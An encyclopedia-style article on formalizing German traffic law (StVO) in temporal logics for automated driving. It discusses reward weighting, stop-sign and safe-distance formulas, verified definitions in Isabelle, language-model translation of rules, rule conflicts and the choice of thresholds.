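# Formalized traffic rules in temporal logic as driving rewards and constraints

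## Driving rewards, constraints and temporal logic

Formalized traffic rules are provisions of road traffic law that researchers have rewritten as formulas in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what holds always, eventually, previously or until something else happens. In automated driving, a program can check a recorded drive against such a formula, a learning algorithm can use the degree of compliance as a reward, and a planner can discard any manoeuvre that would break the rule. Much of the work comes from the Technical University of Munich and is based on German law.

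For example, the German Road Traffic Regulation (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, StVO), as reproduced by bimpedia from the official text, requires drivers to stop and give way at a stop sign (sign 206). Where there is no stop line, they must stop at the point from which they can see the other road. The provision does not specify how many seconds the stop must last or the speed below which a car counts as stationary. In Austria, which has an equivalent sign, the Supreme Court (OGH, 1970) held that drivers must not break off the stop too early, and that at a stop line they must wait until conditions ensure that they can give way. This ties the length of the stop to the traffic but does not set a figure.

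An engineer can encode this duty as a penalty when training a car. Each time the car crosses the line without stopping, the training program subtracts a number, say 5, from a running score that also rewards distance covered and a smooth ride. Whether the car learns to stop depends on how the penalty compares with the reward it gains by driving on.

The engineer can instead write the rule as a formula and score the car by how well it complies. If standing still means a speed below 0.1 m/s, a car that rolls over the line at 0.5 m/s misses the condition by 0.4 m/s, and one that drives through at 8 m/s misses it by 7.9 m/s. This signed margin is called robustness.

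Alternatively, the formula can serve as a hard constraint, which filters the car's options. Before the car acts, software checks each option and rejects any that would take the car across the line without stopping, however much time it would save.

### Reward, policy and planner

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves by trial and error. At each time step it observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a single number, the reward, which a reward function computes from the action and the resulting state. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that maximises the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

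Training produces a policy, which maps situations to actions and is usually a neural network in current systems. The designer writes the reward function but not the policy, so any gap between what the reward function scores and what the designer intended can affect how the vehicle drives.

A planner is the part of a driving system that decides where the car goes next. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe a common two-level arrangement in which a behaviour planner selects a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and a motion planner computes the exact trajectory. A learned policy can do either job or control steering and acceleration directly. The ego vehicle is the car whose behaviour a system controls or judges.

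### The weights in a driving reward

Driving has several aims at once, and a reward is one number. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. Most of the designs they reviewed add the terms up:

r = r_safety + r_progress + r_comfort + r_rules

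Others give each term a weight:

r = w_safety · r_safety + w_progress · r_progress + w_comfort · r_comfort + w_rules · r_rules

The plain sum is the weighted sum with every weight set to 1, so how much each term counts depends on its units. Measuring progress in metres instead of kilometres makes it count a thousand times as much.

The size of the penalty can determine whether the car obeys a stop sign. Suppose the progress term gives 0.1 points per metre, and stopping delays the car by six seconds at 10 m/s. In an episode of fixed length, the car loses 60 metres of progress, or 6 points. The policy with the highest return therefore runs the stop sign if the penalty is 5 points, but stops if it is 7. The StVO lists disregard of the sign as an administrative offence, but it doesn't specify how to weigh a stop against metres of progress or a passenger's comfort, so the designer has to invent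 those weights.

Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for balancing the terms of a reward, and many designers tune the weights by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids hand-tuning by inferring a reward or its weights from recordings of expert drivers, but it requires heavy computation and varied data. It would presumably also reproduce the drivers' habits at stop signs, lawful or not. Weights that suit one manoeuvre or context may not suit another.

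An additive reward can teach a policy to stay stopped at a green light. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) report this in *CaRL*, where they retrained Roach, a popular reinforcement learning planner for the driving simulator CARLA. Roach's reward adds terms for speed, position and orientation, among others, and the speed term gives a steady reward while the car stands at a red light. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and the policy sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green phase and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, though the final policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

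A larger mini-batch, the portion of experience used for each training update, reduced the average driving score from 34 to 2. This score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. On many routes the model had learned not to drive at all, which kept the position and orientation terms high but sacrificed speed.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a single source of reward, the share of the route completed. Lesser infractions such as speeding multiply that reward by a factor below 1, and a collision ends the episode, so the agent can earn nothing more. This design scored 38 at the larger mini-batch. It is simpler and a good argument against long sums, but they still had to choose the size of each factor and a final deduction, which they set at 1 for collisions and red-light violations and at 0 for everything else.

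### Statements about time

A temporal logic formula describes a whole drive, represented as a sequence of snapshots, perhaps ten per second. Ordinary logic can describe one snapshot, for example that the light is red and the car is stationary. Temporal operators relate what is true in different snapshots.

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning at a given moment | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G | The statement holds now and at every later moment | The ego vehicle stays within the speed limit |
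| Eventually | F | The statement holds now or at some later moment | A car on the access ramp will reach the main carriageway |
| Once | O | The statement holds now or held at some earlier moment | The ego vehicle has stood still in front of the line |
| Previously | P | The statement held one moment ago | A car is cutting in now and was not cutting in one moment ago, so the cut-in has just begun |
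| Until | U | One statement holds at every moment up to the one at which another becomes true | The ego vehicle stays behind the line until the light turns green |

"Until" usually also requires the second event to happen, so a recording that ends while the light is still red fails the example in the table. A weaker version drops that requirement. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues needed only the other four operators for German motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

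For junctions, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* added "next", which refers to the next moment, and "since", the past-time counterpart of "until". Its rule on yellow lights uses "since" to forbid the car from crossing if it has been able to brake in time ever since the light turned yellow.

Their stop-sign rule, with the predicate names shortened and the waiting time filled in, reads:

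G( (passes_stop_line ∧ at_stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light) ⇒ O( G[0, 3 s]( stop_line_in_front ∧ standstill ) ) )

The signs ∧, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "not" and "if … then". The inner G means that the car stands still for three seconds with the line ahead of it, and the O means that this stop began at some point in the past. The arrow makes such a stop a condition for passing the line at a stop sign, unless a working traffic light controls the junction. The outer G applies this requirement to every moment of the drive. A car that never comes to a stop sign satisfies the formula automatically.

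The formula covers the duty to stop at sign 206 but not the duty to give way. A separate rule covers giving way by forbidding the ego vehicle to enter the intersection if doing so would endanger a vehicle with the right of way.

### Predicates and the choice of logic

The terms inside the formula, such as "standstill", are predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the scene that software evaluates from positions, speeds and map data. The ego vehicle is at a standstill if its speed is within a small tolerance of zero. A stop line is in front of the vehicle if it belongs to the stretch of lane the vehicle occupies and is less than a set distance ahead. For their junction rules, Maierhofer and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.1 m/s, the distance at 1.0 m and the waiting time at 3.0 s, all of which are user-defined parameters.

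How much of the stop-sign duty a formula can express depends on the logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the order of events but not how long they last. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) formalizes traffic rules in LTL. In this logic, the stop-sign duty becomes "the car does not cross the line until it has stood still", which a standstill of a tenth of a second satisfies. At a fixed sampling rate, an engineer could encode a duration with a chain of "next" operators, using thirty of them for three seconds at ten snapshots per second. The resulting formula is clumsy and changes with the sampling rate.

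Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to the operators, such as the [0, 3 s] in the stop-sign formula. In the Munich group's work on motorways, software first evaluates each predicate as true or false over time, then passes the results to a monitor, the program that checks a trajectory against a formula. The monitor therefore can't distinguish the car that crept over the line at 0.5 m/s from the one that crossed it at 8 m/s, since both broke the rule.

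Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the time intervals but states conditions on measured quantities, such as "speed below 0.1 m/s" instead of "standstill". Its standard reference is a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic on monitoring continuous signals, which *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites. Because STL uses the measured values, a monitor can report both whether a rule is satisfied and by what margin. This margin makes a graded reward possible, and Manas and colleagues consider it useful for duties the law leaves vague, such as keeping a "sufficient" distance.

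### Road maps and recorded traffic

A predicate about a stop line requires a map that includes stop lines. Much of the Munich research uses CommonRoad, the university's collection of benchmark scenarios and tools for motion planning, which includes a common format for road networks. The format represents roads as lanelets, short drivable segments that Bender, Ziegler and Stiller described in 2014. Each lanelet lies between a left and a right boundary, which are chains of straight lines and determine its direction of travel.

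Each lanelet links to its predecessors, successors and neighbours on either side, and a lane is a sequence of lanelets joined end to end. Motorway lanelets also have a type, such as main carriageway, access ramp or shoulder. At a junction, a lanelet can also refer to a stop line, traffic signs and a traffic light. Two vehicles are "in the same lane" if they occupy lanes that share a lanelet.

Maierhofer and colleagues derived right-of-way priority values from the StVO, and the vehicle with the higher value goes first. The values are 1 for a stop sign, 2 for a give-way sign, 3 for an approach without a priority sign, and 4 or 5 for most movements from a priority road.

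The group took its real driving data from two sets of drone recordings. The highD dataset contains vehicle trajectories from German motorways, and the motorway study evaluated more than 2,500 of them, each several seconds long. The inD dataset contains trajectories of road users at German intersections. Both inD sites in the intersection study had signs but no traffic lights, so the group generated its traffic-light scenes in SUMO, a traffic simulator. It also built test scenarios by hand for all of its formalized rules, because the recorded and simulated traffic might not contain certain situations.

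### Rules as limits on a planner

In a planner, a rule can restrict the choice of manoeuvre or the shape of the trajectory. Manas and colleagues describe a system that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and removes the manoeuvres that would break them. In a no-passing zone, for example, it disables lane changes for overtaking. At a lower level, a motion planner can treat a rule as an inequality that every trajectory must satisfy, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. Where the law tolerates exceptions, engineers often turn the rule into a penalty in the planner's cost function, and they must again choose the size of the penalty.

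Strict exclusion is also difficult, because rules can conflict. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle. One way to handle such conflicts is a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority. In *Formal methods to comply with rules*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2022) give an example in which clearance to pedestrians comes before staying in lane, and staying in lane comes before the speed limit. They also note that there is no consensus on how, and to what extent, automated vehicles should follow the rules of the road. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues take the more confident view that engineers can fully control a vehicle's compliance unless other road users break the rules first.

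Compliance in that sense means compliance with the formulas. The stop-sign formula contains no weight that trades legality against comfort, and a lawyer can compare it with the legal provision it represents, which nobody can do with a penalty of 5. But someone still decided that a stop takes three seconds and what counts as standing still. The Munich group's two rule sets differ tenfold on the latter, with a tolerance of 0.01 m/s on motorways and 0.1 m/s at intersections. Does formalization remove the arbitrary choices of a hand-made driving reward, or does it move them to the selection of rules, predicates and thresholds?

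## Translating a traffic law into a formula

The Munich group's method for turning German traffic law into formulas has four steps. In their motorway study, Maierhofer and colleagues first extract the relevant rules from legal sources: the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the 1968 treaty that many national codes build on), court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. They then restate each rule in precise natural language and specify when it applies. Next they define the predicates and functions needed to formalize that sentence, such as "in the same lane", so that they can reuse them for other rules. Finally they combine the predicates into an MTL formula that matches the sentence.

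The concretized sentence lets lawyers compare the formalized rule with the statute without reading MTL. Much of the interpretation happens in writing this sentence. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases despite a lack of evidence, and that this problem largely disappears when a vehicle records its surroundings. That is probably part of the explanation. But the word "sufficient" also lets the required distance vary with conditions such as wet roads and worn tyres without the law listing them, and even a perfect recording doesn't settle which distance is sufficient.

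### Safe distance: section 4(1)

Section 4(1) of the StVO, in the translation that Esterle and colleagues quote, requires a driver to keep, "as a rule", enough distance from the vehicle in front to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. The section also restricts braking by the driver in front, so Maierhofer and colleagues split it into two rules, R_G1 for the distance and R_G2 for unnecessary braking.

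The sentence for R_G1 requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance from the vehicles ahead in its lane, so that it can avoid hitting any of them even if one or more suddenly stop. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle has a fixed time t_c from the start of the cut-in to restore the safe distance.

Section 4(1) doesn't mention cutting in. Some allowance for it is necessary, since otherwise any driver could put the ego vehicle in breach by moving in front of it. The words "as a rule" permit this allowance and perhaps others, but the concretized rule contains only this one.

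With the predicate names slightly shortened, the formula is:

G( ( in_same_lane(ego, other) ∧ in_front_of(ego, other) ∧ ¬O[0, t_c]( cut_in(other, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(other, ego)) ) ) ⇒ keeps_safe_distance(ego, other) )

| Part of the formula | Meaning | Counterpart in section 4(1) |
|---|---|---|
| in_same_lane ∧ in_front_of | The other vehicle is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane | One vehicle moves behind another |
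| cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) | The other vehicle starts to cut in at this moment | None |
| ¬O[0, t_c]( … ) | No such cut-in has started within the last t_c seconds | None |
| keeps_safe_distance | The gap is larger than a computed stopping margin | A "sufficient" distance |
| G | The rule applies at every moment | "As a rule" |

The group set t_c to three seconds. For three seconds from the moment the intruder's body crosses the lane marking at an angle towards the ego vehicle's lane, the "if" part of the formula is false, so any gap complies. After that, the ego vehicle must keep the full distance, even if a slow intruder is still straddling the line.

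The formula is also more lenient than the sentence, in ways that a lawyer who checked only the sentence would miss. The sentence excuses a short gap that the other vehicle has caused. The formula suspends the duty after every cut-in, including one by a car that the ego vehicle was already following too closely from the next lane. During the suspension, the ego vehicle may accelerate. Because the definition of a cut-in depends on the heading of the car cutting in, a car that straightens up briefly and then turns in again starts a second cut-in and a new three-second allowance.

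### The stop sign: R-IN1

In their intersection study, Maierhofer and colleagues base R-IN1, whose formula appears in the previous section, on sections 8(1) and 41(1) of the StVO and the annex entries for the stop sign (206) and the stop line (294). Their more precise wording of the law requires the ego vehicle to stop in front of the line associated with the sign for at least a set time before it enters the intersection.

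The third step breaks this sentence into conditions that a program can test. "Passing the stop line" means that the line is in front of the vehicle now but not at the next moment. "At a stop sign" means that the map links a stop sign to a lanelet the vehicle occupies in its direction of travel. The fourth step joins these conditions into the formula.

The formula requires a stop only at a stop line, but the StVO also requires one where there is no line, at the point where the driver can see the other road. If the map contains no stop line, the "if" part of the formula never becomes true, so a car that drives past the stop sign without stopping still satisfies the formula. This is called vacuous satisfaction. The visibility condition would have been hard to include because the study assumes that the ego vehicle has an unobstructed view of the intersection.

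The operator "once" has no time limit in R-IN1, so on a drive past two stop signs, a proper stop at the first would also satisfy the rule at the second. The group avoids this by assuming that each evaluated scenario contains a single intersection, and it notes that a vehicle can update the scenario frequently. Whether the rule is correct then depends on where the software cuts the recording, which neither the statute nor the formula specifies.

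### Consideration for others: section 1(2)

Some duties don't describe a specific situation. Section 1(2) of the StVO, for example, requires road users not to harm or endanger anyone, and not to obstruct or inconvenience anyone more than the circumstances make unavoidable. The Munich group cites this duty as a basis for narrower rules, but neither of its rule sets contains a formula for the duty as a whole.

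On motorways, section 1(2) supports the rule against impeding the traffic flow (R_G4) and a rule about vehicles entering from an access ramp (R_I5). R_I5 forbids the ego vehicle to move into the rightmost lane when a vehicle ahead is about to enter from the ramp. It doesn't constrain an ego vehicle already in that lane, although a considerate driver there might slow down or move over. At junctions, "not endangering" another vehicle means not making it brake and leaving a minimum time between the two vehicles' use of the area where their paths cross. The intersection study leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, to whom drivers arguably owe the most consideration.

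These fragments are useful, but adding more of them would not produce the general duty. Software must be able to compute a formula's "if" and "then" parts from positions, speeds and a map, and that data doesn't include annoyance. Whether an obstruction was "unavoidable" also depends on what the driver could have done instead, while a temporal logic formula evaluates one drive at a time. A predicate can contain a small hypothetical. The yellow-light rule, for example, calculates whether the car could have stopped. This works because the alternative action is known in advance, whereas under section 1(2) it could be almost anything.

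### Linear temporal logic for dual carriageways

Esterle and colleagues wrote their rules for dual carriageways in LTL. They separated each provision into a premise and a conclusion, added every exception to the premise in negated form, and broke both parts into predicates. The ban on passing on the right, for instance, applies if the car is not in a diverging or acceleration lane, traffic is not dense, and the road is either a motorway or outside a built-up area.

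LTL suits manoeuvres defined by the order of events. In passing on the right, the ego vehicle is behind another car, then to its right, then in front of it. In a zipper merge, cars from two lanes take turns where one lane ends, so the car directly ahead of the ego vehicle before the merging point should no longer be directly ahead after it, because a car from the ending lane has moved in between. Existing software can turn such formulas into monitors, and the group used Spot, a library that converts LTL into automata.

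LTL has no durations, and this affects what the formalized law requires. The LTL safe-distance rule applies at all times and has no allowance for cut-ins, so a driver breaks it as soon as another car cuts them off. R_G1, written in MTL, gives that driver three seconds to restore the safe distance.

Court decisions matter as much as the choice of logic. The StVO doesn't define overtaking, and earlier work treated it as changing lanes, passing and returning. Esterle and colleagues cite a 1968 Federal Court of Justice decision that passing alone is enough. The overtaking vehicle must also be "substantially" faster. They took a figure of 10 km/h from a ruling on trucks and applied it to cars because they had no other figure.

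### Definitions proved in Isabelle

The earlier definition of overtaking comes from *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The group, which included legal scholars from Würzburg, wrote the structure of each rule in LTL and defined the predicates in higher-order logic, which is expressive enough for geometry and the physics of braking. They regard defining the predicates as the hard part of the work.

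Their safe-distance predicate shows what a proof can add. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, had already pointed out that the Vienna Convention doesn't define how large a safe distance is, and had supplied a proven definition for drivers who react instantly. The 2017 version adds a reaction time δ. The car ahead, at speed v_o, brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration b_o. The ego vehicle, at speed v_e, carries on for δ seconds and then brakes with deceleration b_e. A comparison of the two stopping points gives the required gap:

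D₁ = v_e·δ + v_e²/(2b_e) − v_o²/(2b_o)

In the paper's overtaking example, the ego vehicle is driving at 16.7 m/s and approaches a car driving at 11.1 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s² and the reaction time is one second, so D₁ is 26.4 m.

Comparing stopping points is not always enough. If the ego vehicle has the better brakes, it may be due to stop well behind the other vehicle's final position and still hit it while both are moving. For that case the proof yields a second expression:

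D₂ = (v_e − v_o)·δ + b_o·δ²/2 + (v_e − v_o + b_o·δ)²/(2(b_e − b_o))

If an ego vehicle at 30 m/s can brake at 10 m/s², the truck ahead is at 20 m/s and can brake at only 3 m/s², and the reaction time is again one second, then D₁ is 8.3 m and D₂ is 23.6 m. A monitor that used only D₁ would therefore approve gaps that end in a collision. The motorway rule set uses only D₁, but it also assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the one behind, which rules this case out.

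A proof checked in Isabelle shows that the checker accepts a gap exactly when no collision can follow under these assumptions, and Isabelle generated the monitoring code from the verified definitions. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) published a safe-distance proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of machine-checked proofs, under the same title as the earlier paper. Such a proof rules out errors in the algebra, but it can't establish that section 4(1) requires a one-second reaction time.

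A proof also cannot settle what a phrase means. Section 5(4) requires a driver who has overtaken to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues formalized this to mean that the car begins to merge if, and only if, the gap to the overtaken vehicle is large enough. A trajectory they tested from an existing motion planner failed the "if" half because it did not merge at the required moment. It passed once they weakened the rule to "merge only if the gap is large enough". Esterle and colleagues adopted a similar weakening because the duty to keep right has many exceptions. The weaker rule prevents a dangerous return, but a car that never leaves the left lane also satisfies it.

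The definition of overtaking has a similar side effect. The verified detector discards a lane change to the left if no return follows. If a driver endangers a following car while pulling out, passes the car ahead, and then stays in the left lane, the maneuver doesn't count as overtaking, so the rule on pulling out doesn't apply.

### Spatial logics and timed automata

Other formal languages are based on space or clocks. In a spatial logic for motorways, a formula describes how vehicles occupy stretches of lane, which is useful for questions about free space and lane changes. *Spatial Reasoning about Motorway Traffic Safety with Isabelle/HOL* (Linker, 2018) embeds such a logic in Isabelle. Its model leaves out much of the detail of vehicle motion, emphasises the space around each car, and can represent different types of sensors. Leaving out this detail can make it easier to prove properties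 of all possible traffic situations, but someone still has to connect the abstract stretches of lane to measured speeds and braking distances.

A timed automaton is a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. For a stop sign, moving from "approaching" to "standing" might set a clock to zero, and the car could move to "free to go" only when the clock reaches three seconds. The survey by Manas and colleagues describes a project that uses timed automata to build a machine-readable Digital Highway Code. The format is easy to follow step by step, and verification software can explore every path through it. But a rule that applies everywhere, such as keeping a safe distance, is more compact as a single formula than as a condition attached to many states.

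MTL seems a reasonable compromise for checking recorded or planned trajectories against German law, partly because its predicates can use definitions verified in Isabelle.

### Translation by language models

Translating each provision by hand is slow and requires people who know both law and logic. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) tested whether language models could produce the formulas. They built a set of 50 traffic rules from the StVO, the Vienna Convention and earlier research, each paired with a reference formula in MTL. They gave the model an instruction, a template of permitted operators, a list of predicates and two worked examples. In one condition, the examples also showed the reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought prompting).

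| Model | Correct with step-by-step examples | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.91% | 43.75% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.66% | 39.58% |
| StarCoder | 50.00% | 12.50% |
| Falcon-7b | 37.50% | 12.50% |
| Bloomz | 22.91% | 10.41% |

Even with a majority vote over five runs, the best setup got about 27% of the rules wrong. Every formula from GPT-4 was grammatical. Most of its mistakes were wrong logical connectives, such as a misplaced "if … then", and wrong predicates were the next most common. These errors are hard to spot because the formula parses and looks plausible. The developers intended the system to draft formulas for human experts to correct.

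People had also done much of the legal interpretation before the models began. The StVO requires a speed that keeps the vehicle under constant control, and Manas and colleagues describe replacing such vague phrases by hand with concrete terms such as a speed below the maximum limit. Esterle and colleagues interpret the same duty through the forces the tyres can transmit. A car travelling just under the limit on ice could satisfy the first version and break the second.

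A correct translation can also preserve a mistake in the input. One rule in the test set requires the ego vehicle to give way to pedestrians and cyclists at roundabouts and crossroads unless sign 205 indicates otherwise, and the reference formula exempts the ego vehicle when it is at sign 205. Sign 205 is the give-way sign, so a model that reproduced this formula would score a point for removing the duty to yield where the sign requires it.

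*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses harder legal material, 20 rules that German courts derived from sign 295, the solid white line, and keeps their original legal phrasing. It translates them into Prolog, a logic programming language that researchers used in the 1980s to formalize the British Nationality Act. Unlike MTL, Prolog has no built-in operators for "always" or "within three seconds".

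Their prompt has the model work in stages, in which it identifies who must do what, describes the traffic scene (including facts the rule doesn't state), writes the code and explains it. With GPT-4.1, this produced correct code for 75% of the 20 rules. Prompts with 19 examples but no stages reached 60% from ordinary language and 55% from controlled English. The lead over the ordinary-language prompt is only three rules. The 25% error rate is close to TR2MTL's, but the two test sets are too different for a direct comparison. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, so neither result is a good guide to what the best systems of late 2026 could do.

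In this approach the model itself concretizes the law, without a lawyer's approval. In the study's worked example, one of the unstated facts it supplies is that a road with a solid white line has a lane in each direction. But the Munich motorway model contains solid lines between lanes that run the same way. The error does no harm here because the resulting code explicitly mentions the oncoming lane, but a reviewer has to check the supplied facts as well as the code.

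### Contradictions between rules

Formalizing a traffic law can expose conflicts already in it. On a motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but the zipper merge rule requires drivers to let cars in from an ending lane. Esterle and colleagues found that the StVO doesn't make the second rule an exception to the first, and they called for a clarification. They formalized the zipper merge but left right of way to future work, so the conflict doesn't arise in their published rule set.

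Two formulas contradict each other if no drive can satisfy both. For LTL, software can test this by converting each formula into an automaton and searching for a sequence of snapshots that both automata accept. This test is weak on its own, because most traffic rules have the form "whenever A, then B", and a drive that triggers none of them satisfies them all. A useful check must require the triggering situations to occur together. It must also account for physics, since a sequence of snapshots may satisfy both formulas and still be impossible for a real car. Maierhofer and colleagues mention earlier work that searched for inconsistencies in Austrian regulations, but it dealt with road infrastructure, not vehicle movement.

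The motorway rules show why such a check is worthwhile. The plain-language version of R_G2, the rule against unnecessary braking, permits hard braking when the ego vehicle no longer has a safe distance to a vehicle ahead in its lane. The printed definition, however, treats hard braking as unnecessary if any vehicle ahead in the lane is at a safe distance and is not braking comparably hard.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when a car cuts in 10 m ahead at 25 m/s, while a third car drives steadily far ahead in the same lane. R_G1 gives the ego vehicle three seconds to restore a safe distance from the car that cut in. Because of the third car, R_G2 limits the ego vehicle's braking to 2 m/s². Braking at that rate leaves a gap of 4 m after three seconds, but the safe distance under the study's parameters is 6.2 m. Unless it changes lane, the ego vehicle must break one of the two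 rules.

The same definition also mistakenly links "the car is braking" to the remaining conditions with an implication arrow instead of "and". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so the formula, read literally, classifies a car that isn't braking as braking unnecessarily. The group's software can't have followed that reading, since it found hardly any unnecessary braking in recorded traffic. A lawyer who approved the sentence would have had no reason to object, because both errors arose later, when the sentence was translated into a formula.

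## Defining predicates and setting their thresholds

The motorway rule against unnecessary braking, R_G2, is one of the shortest in the Munich set: G(¬unnecessary_braking). The predicate's definition alone determines how hard a driver may brake and for what reason. The speed rule, R_G3, is similar. It joins four predicates with "and", one for each kind of speed limit.

To evaluate the motorway rules, Maierhofer and colleagues chose values for 24 parameters. Only the recovery time after a cut-in, t_c, appears in a formula, and the others belong to predicates. Their intersection study lists eight parameters. The tables in both studies label the values "user-defined", but some match legal figures and others describe the vehicle or its sensors. The last column below is inferred from the numbers and from the legal references given for each rule.

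| Parameter | Value | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cap for trucks | 22.22 m/s (80 km/h) | Law |
| Suggested speed where there is no limit | 36.66 m/s (132 km/h) | Official recommendation of 130 km/h |
| Top speed of a vehicle queue, slow traffic and congestion | 60, 30 and 10 km/h, with at least three vehicles | Legal commentary |
| "Slightly higher" speed when passing a queue on the right | 5.55 m/s (20 km/h) | Legal commentary |
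| Maximum braking, ego vehicle and vehicle ahead | 10 and 10.5 m/s² | Physics, with values chosen by the researchers |
| Reaction time | 0.3 s | The ego vehicle's technology |
| Abrupt braking on a motorway | Harder than 2 m/s² | The researchers |
| Tolerance for slow driving | 15 m/s | The researchers |
| Recovery time after a cut-in | 3.0 s | The researchers |
| Standstill | 0.01 m/s (motorway), 0.1 m/s (intersection) | Measurement error |
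| Duration of a stop, distance to the stop line | 3.0 s, 1.0 m | The researchers |
| Braking expected at a yellow light | Up to 4 m/s² | Possibly court decisions |

### Safe distance

R_G1 uses the formula D₁ for the safe distance, which adds the ego vehicle's reaction and braking distances and subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the study's parameters give a safe distance of 9 + 45 − 42.9 = 11.1 m, which the ego vehicle covers in less than 0.4 seconds.

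The two braking distances almost cancel out, so most of the 11.1 m comes from the reaction time. The result changes a lot with small changes in the assumptions:

| Assumptions, both cars at 30 m/s | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Motorway study | 11.1 m |
| Same, with a reaction time of 1.0 s | 32.1 m |
| Same as the study, but the ego vehicle brakes at only 8 m/s² | 22.4 m |
| Same as the study, but a wet road halves both braking rates | 13.3 m |
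| Values from the overtaking example by Rizaldi and colleagues (8 m/s² for both, 1.0 s) | 30.0 m |

The idea behind the formula comes from the law, but none of these numbers do. According to the legal analysis by Rizaldi and colleagues, German law sets no fixed distance. The distance needed for an emergency stop depends on the road surface, both vehicles' speeds and, if the driver is human, the response time.

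German drivers use a rule of thumb that the following distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, which gives 54 m at 108 km/h. The federal schedule of fines for tailgating starts at half that distance, 27 m. A car following at 12 m would therefore satisfy R_G1, but its driver could still be fined. Some of this difference is defensible, since a machine that reacts in 0.3 s can follow more closely than a human and still stop safely. But the fines depend only on speed and distance, and the motorway study also applied the 0.3 s reaction time to recorded human drivers, few of whom react that fast.

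Maierhofer and colleagues write that R_G1 and the speed limit for the field of view account for the weather, but they do so only if someone changes the parameters when it rains. In the evaluation, the field-of-view limit is a constant 50 m/s (180 km/h). At that speed, a car that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs 250 m to stop, but the evaluation assumes a field of view of only 200 m.

### Traffic flow

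Rule R_G4 forbids impeding the traffic flow. Its predicate "preserves flow" is true if the vehicle's speed is less than 15 m/s below the highest speed it could drive. Where there is no speed limit, the rule uses the suggested speed of 36.66 m/s as a car's highest speed, so a car impedes traffic only below 21.66 m/s (about 78 km/h).

The predicate doesn't account for traffic behind the ego vehicle. A driver doing 70 km/h on an empty motorway breaks the rule, although there is no flow to impede, while one doing 80 km/h in the left lane with a long queue behind complies.

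Because the tolerance is a fixed amount, the rule gets weaker as the speed limit falls. A truck capped at 80 km/h may drive at just over 26 km/h. In roadworks with a limit of 50 km/h, even a stationary car "preserves flow", so only the separate ban on stopping prohibits it from standing still.

The 15 m/s tolerance may be related to trucks, though the paper doesn't explain it. A car stuck behind a truck at 80 km/h is 14.4 m/s below the suggested speed, just inside the tolerance. If the truck slows to 77 km/h, the car is 15.3 m/s below and breaks the rule. Being behind a slow vehicle would excuse the car, but the truck doesn't count as slow because it is still close to its own speed cap, so the car must overtake or keep breaking the rule.

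### Standing still and recovering from a cut-in

Both papers explain the standstill tolerance as an allowance for measurement error. The motorway value of 0.01 m/s is very strict for that purpose, because a car at that speed moves 0.4 mm between frames in a recording with 25 frames per second.

Whether a strict tolerance helps the driver depends on the rule, and the values chosen for motorways and intersections both happen to be the lenient ones. On motorways, where stopping is mostly forbidden, a strict tolerance favours the driver because a car creeping along at 0.05 m/s does not count as stopped. At a stop sign, it would work against the driver, who has to stay within the tolerance for three seconds. The looser intersection value lets the car roll up to 30 cm in that time.

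The three-second requirement has no apparent legal basis, since the duty to stop does not specify a duration. The 1.0 m distance to the stop line is also the researchers' choice. Under R-IN1, a driver who waits ten seconds 1.5 m behind the line has not stopped and must stop again closer to it.

That 1 m threshold can also make the monitor miss a fast car that runs the stop sign. The monitor registers a crossing only if the line is less than 1 m ahead of the car in some snapshot. At ten snapshots per second, a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) moves 1.5 m between snapshots. About one time in three, no snapshot falls within the last metre, and the car satisfies the formula without stopping. At 25 snapshots per second, this can happen only above 90 km/h.

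The motorway paper also doesn't identify a legal source for the three-second recovery after a cut-in, but a simple calculation gives a rough check. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the intruder leaves a gap of 5 m, and the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s², the limit before braking counts as abrupt. The ego vehicle then restores the safe distance in 0.8 s with the study's parameters, or in 2.7 s if the reaction time in the formula is set to 1.0 s. Three seconds would therefore suit a human driver here, and is more than the fast-reacting vehicle described by the study's other parameters needs.

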